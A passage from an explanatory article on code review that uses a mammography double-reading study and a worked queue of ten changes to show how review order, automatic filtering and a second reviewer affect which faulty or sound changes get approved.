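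Adding the second reviewer has a much larger effect. *Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading* covers 99,013 mammograms. The first reader's recalls led to 616 cancer diagnoses, and the second reader's additional recalls led to 82 more. The second reader also recalled 530 women who turned out not to have cancer. A code team that rejects a change whenever either reviewer objects should likewise expect to catch more faults, but also to spend time on a second review and reject more sound changes.

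### A queue of ten

The developer's ten changes show how these choices interact. The four broken changes have a perceived quality of 2, and one of them, the half-finished function, is in the payment code. The retry change looks like a 6, and four of the five sound changes look like an 8. The fifth, the rounding change, rounds tax on payments in a correct but unusual way and looks like a 6.6.

Suppose the developer approves anything that scores at least 6.5 on the earlier formula,

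V = q + 0.2 × (q − b)

with the previous change's quality as the benchmark b. The first change in the queue has no comparison, so its score is q.

The table shows how often the developer makes each of the two possible mistakes. The last two columns assume that automatic checks have removed three of the broken changes, leaving only the one that edits the wrong file, which isn't in the payment code.

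| Order | Retry change approved, all ten | Rounding change rejected, all ten | Retry change approved, filtered | Rounding change rejected, filtered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 40% | 40% | 14% | 57% |
| Most promising first | 0% | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| Most likely to be faulty first | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Greatest possible harm first | 33% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Grouped by type | 33% | 33% | 0% | 50% |

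In the fourth row, the payment changes come first, in random order. In the last row, they are also together and in random order, but they follow a sound change to the help pages.

With a random order, the filter makes the developer less likely to approve the retry change but more likely to reject the rounding change, because both now tend to follow good work. If the most promising changes come first, the developer always catches the retry change but also always rejects the rounding change. If the changes are sorted by likely faults, the developer always approves both, and the filter doesn't help because the one broken change it missed still comes just before the retry change.

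Showing the proposals with the greatest possible harm first works best in this example, especially after filtering, partly because the example favors this order. The developer starts with no recent comparison, and the only broken payment change is one that a compiler would probably catch. If the wrong-file change had also been in the payment code, the retry change would again get through a third of the time. The model also leaves out attention, suspicion of the agent and any memory of the previous night's work.

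That remaining risk is a reason to have a second reviewer read the two payment changes. If each review takes ten minutes, this adds 20 minutes to the night's work, whereas a second review of all seven filtered changes would add 70.
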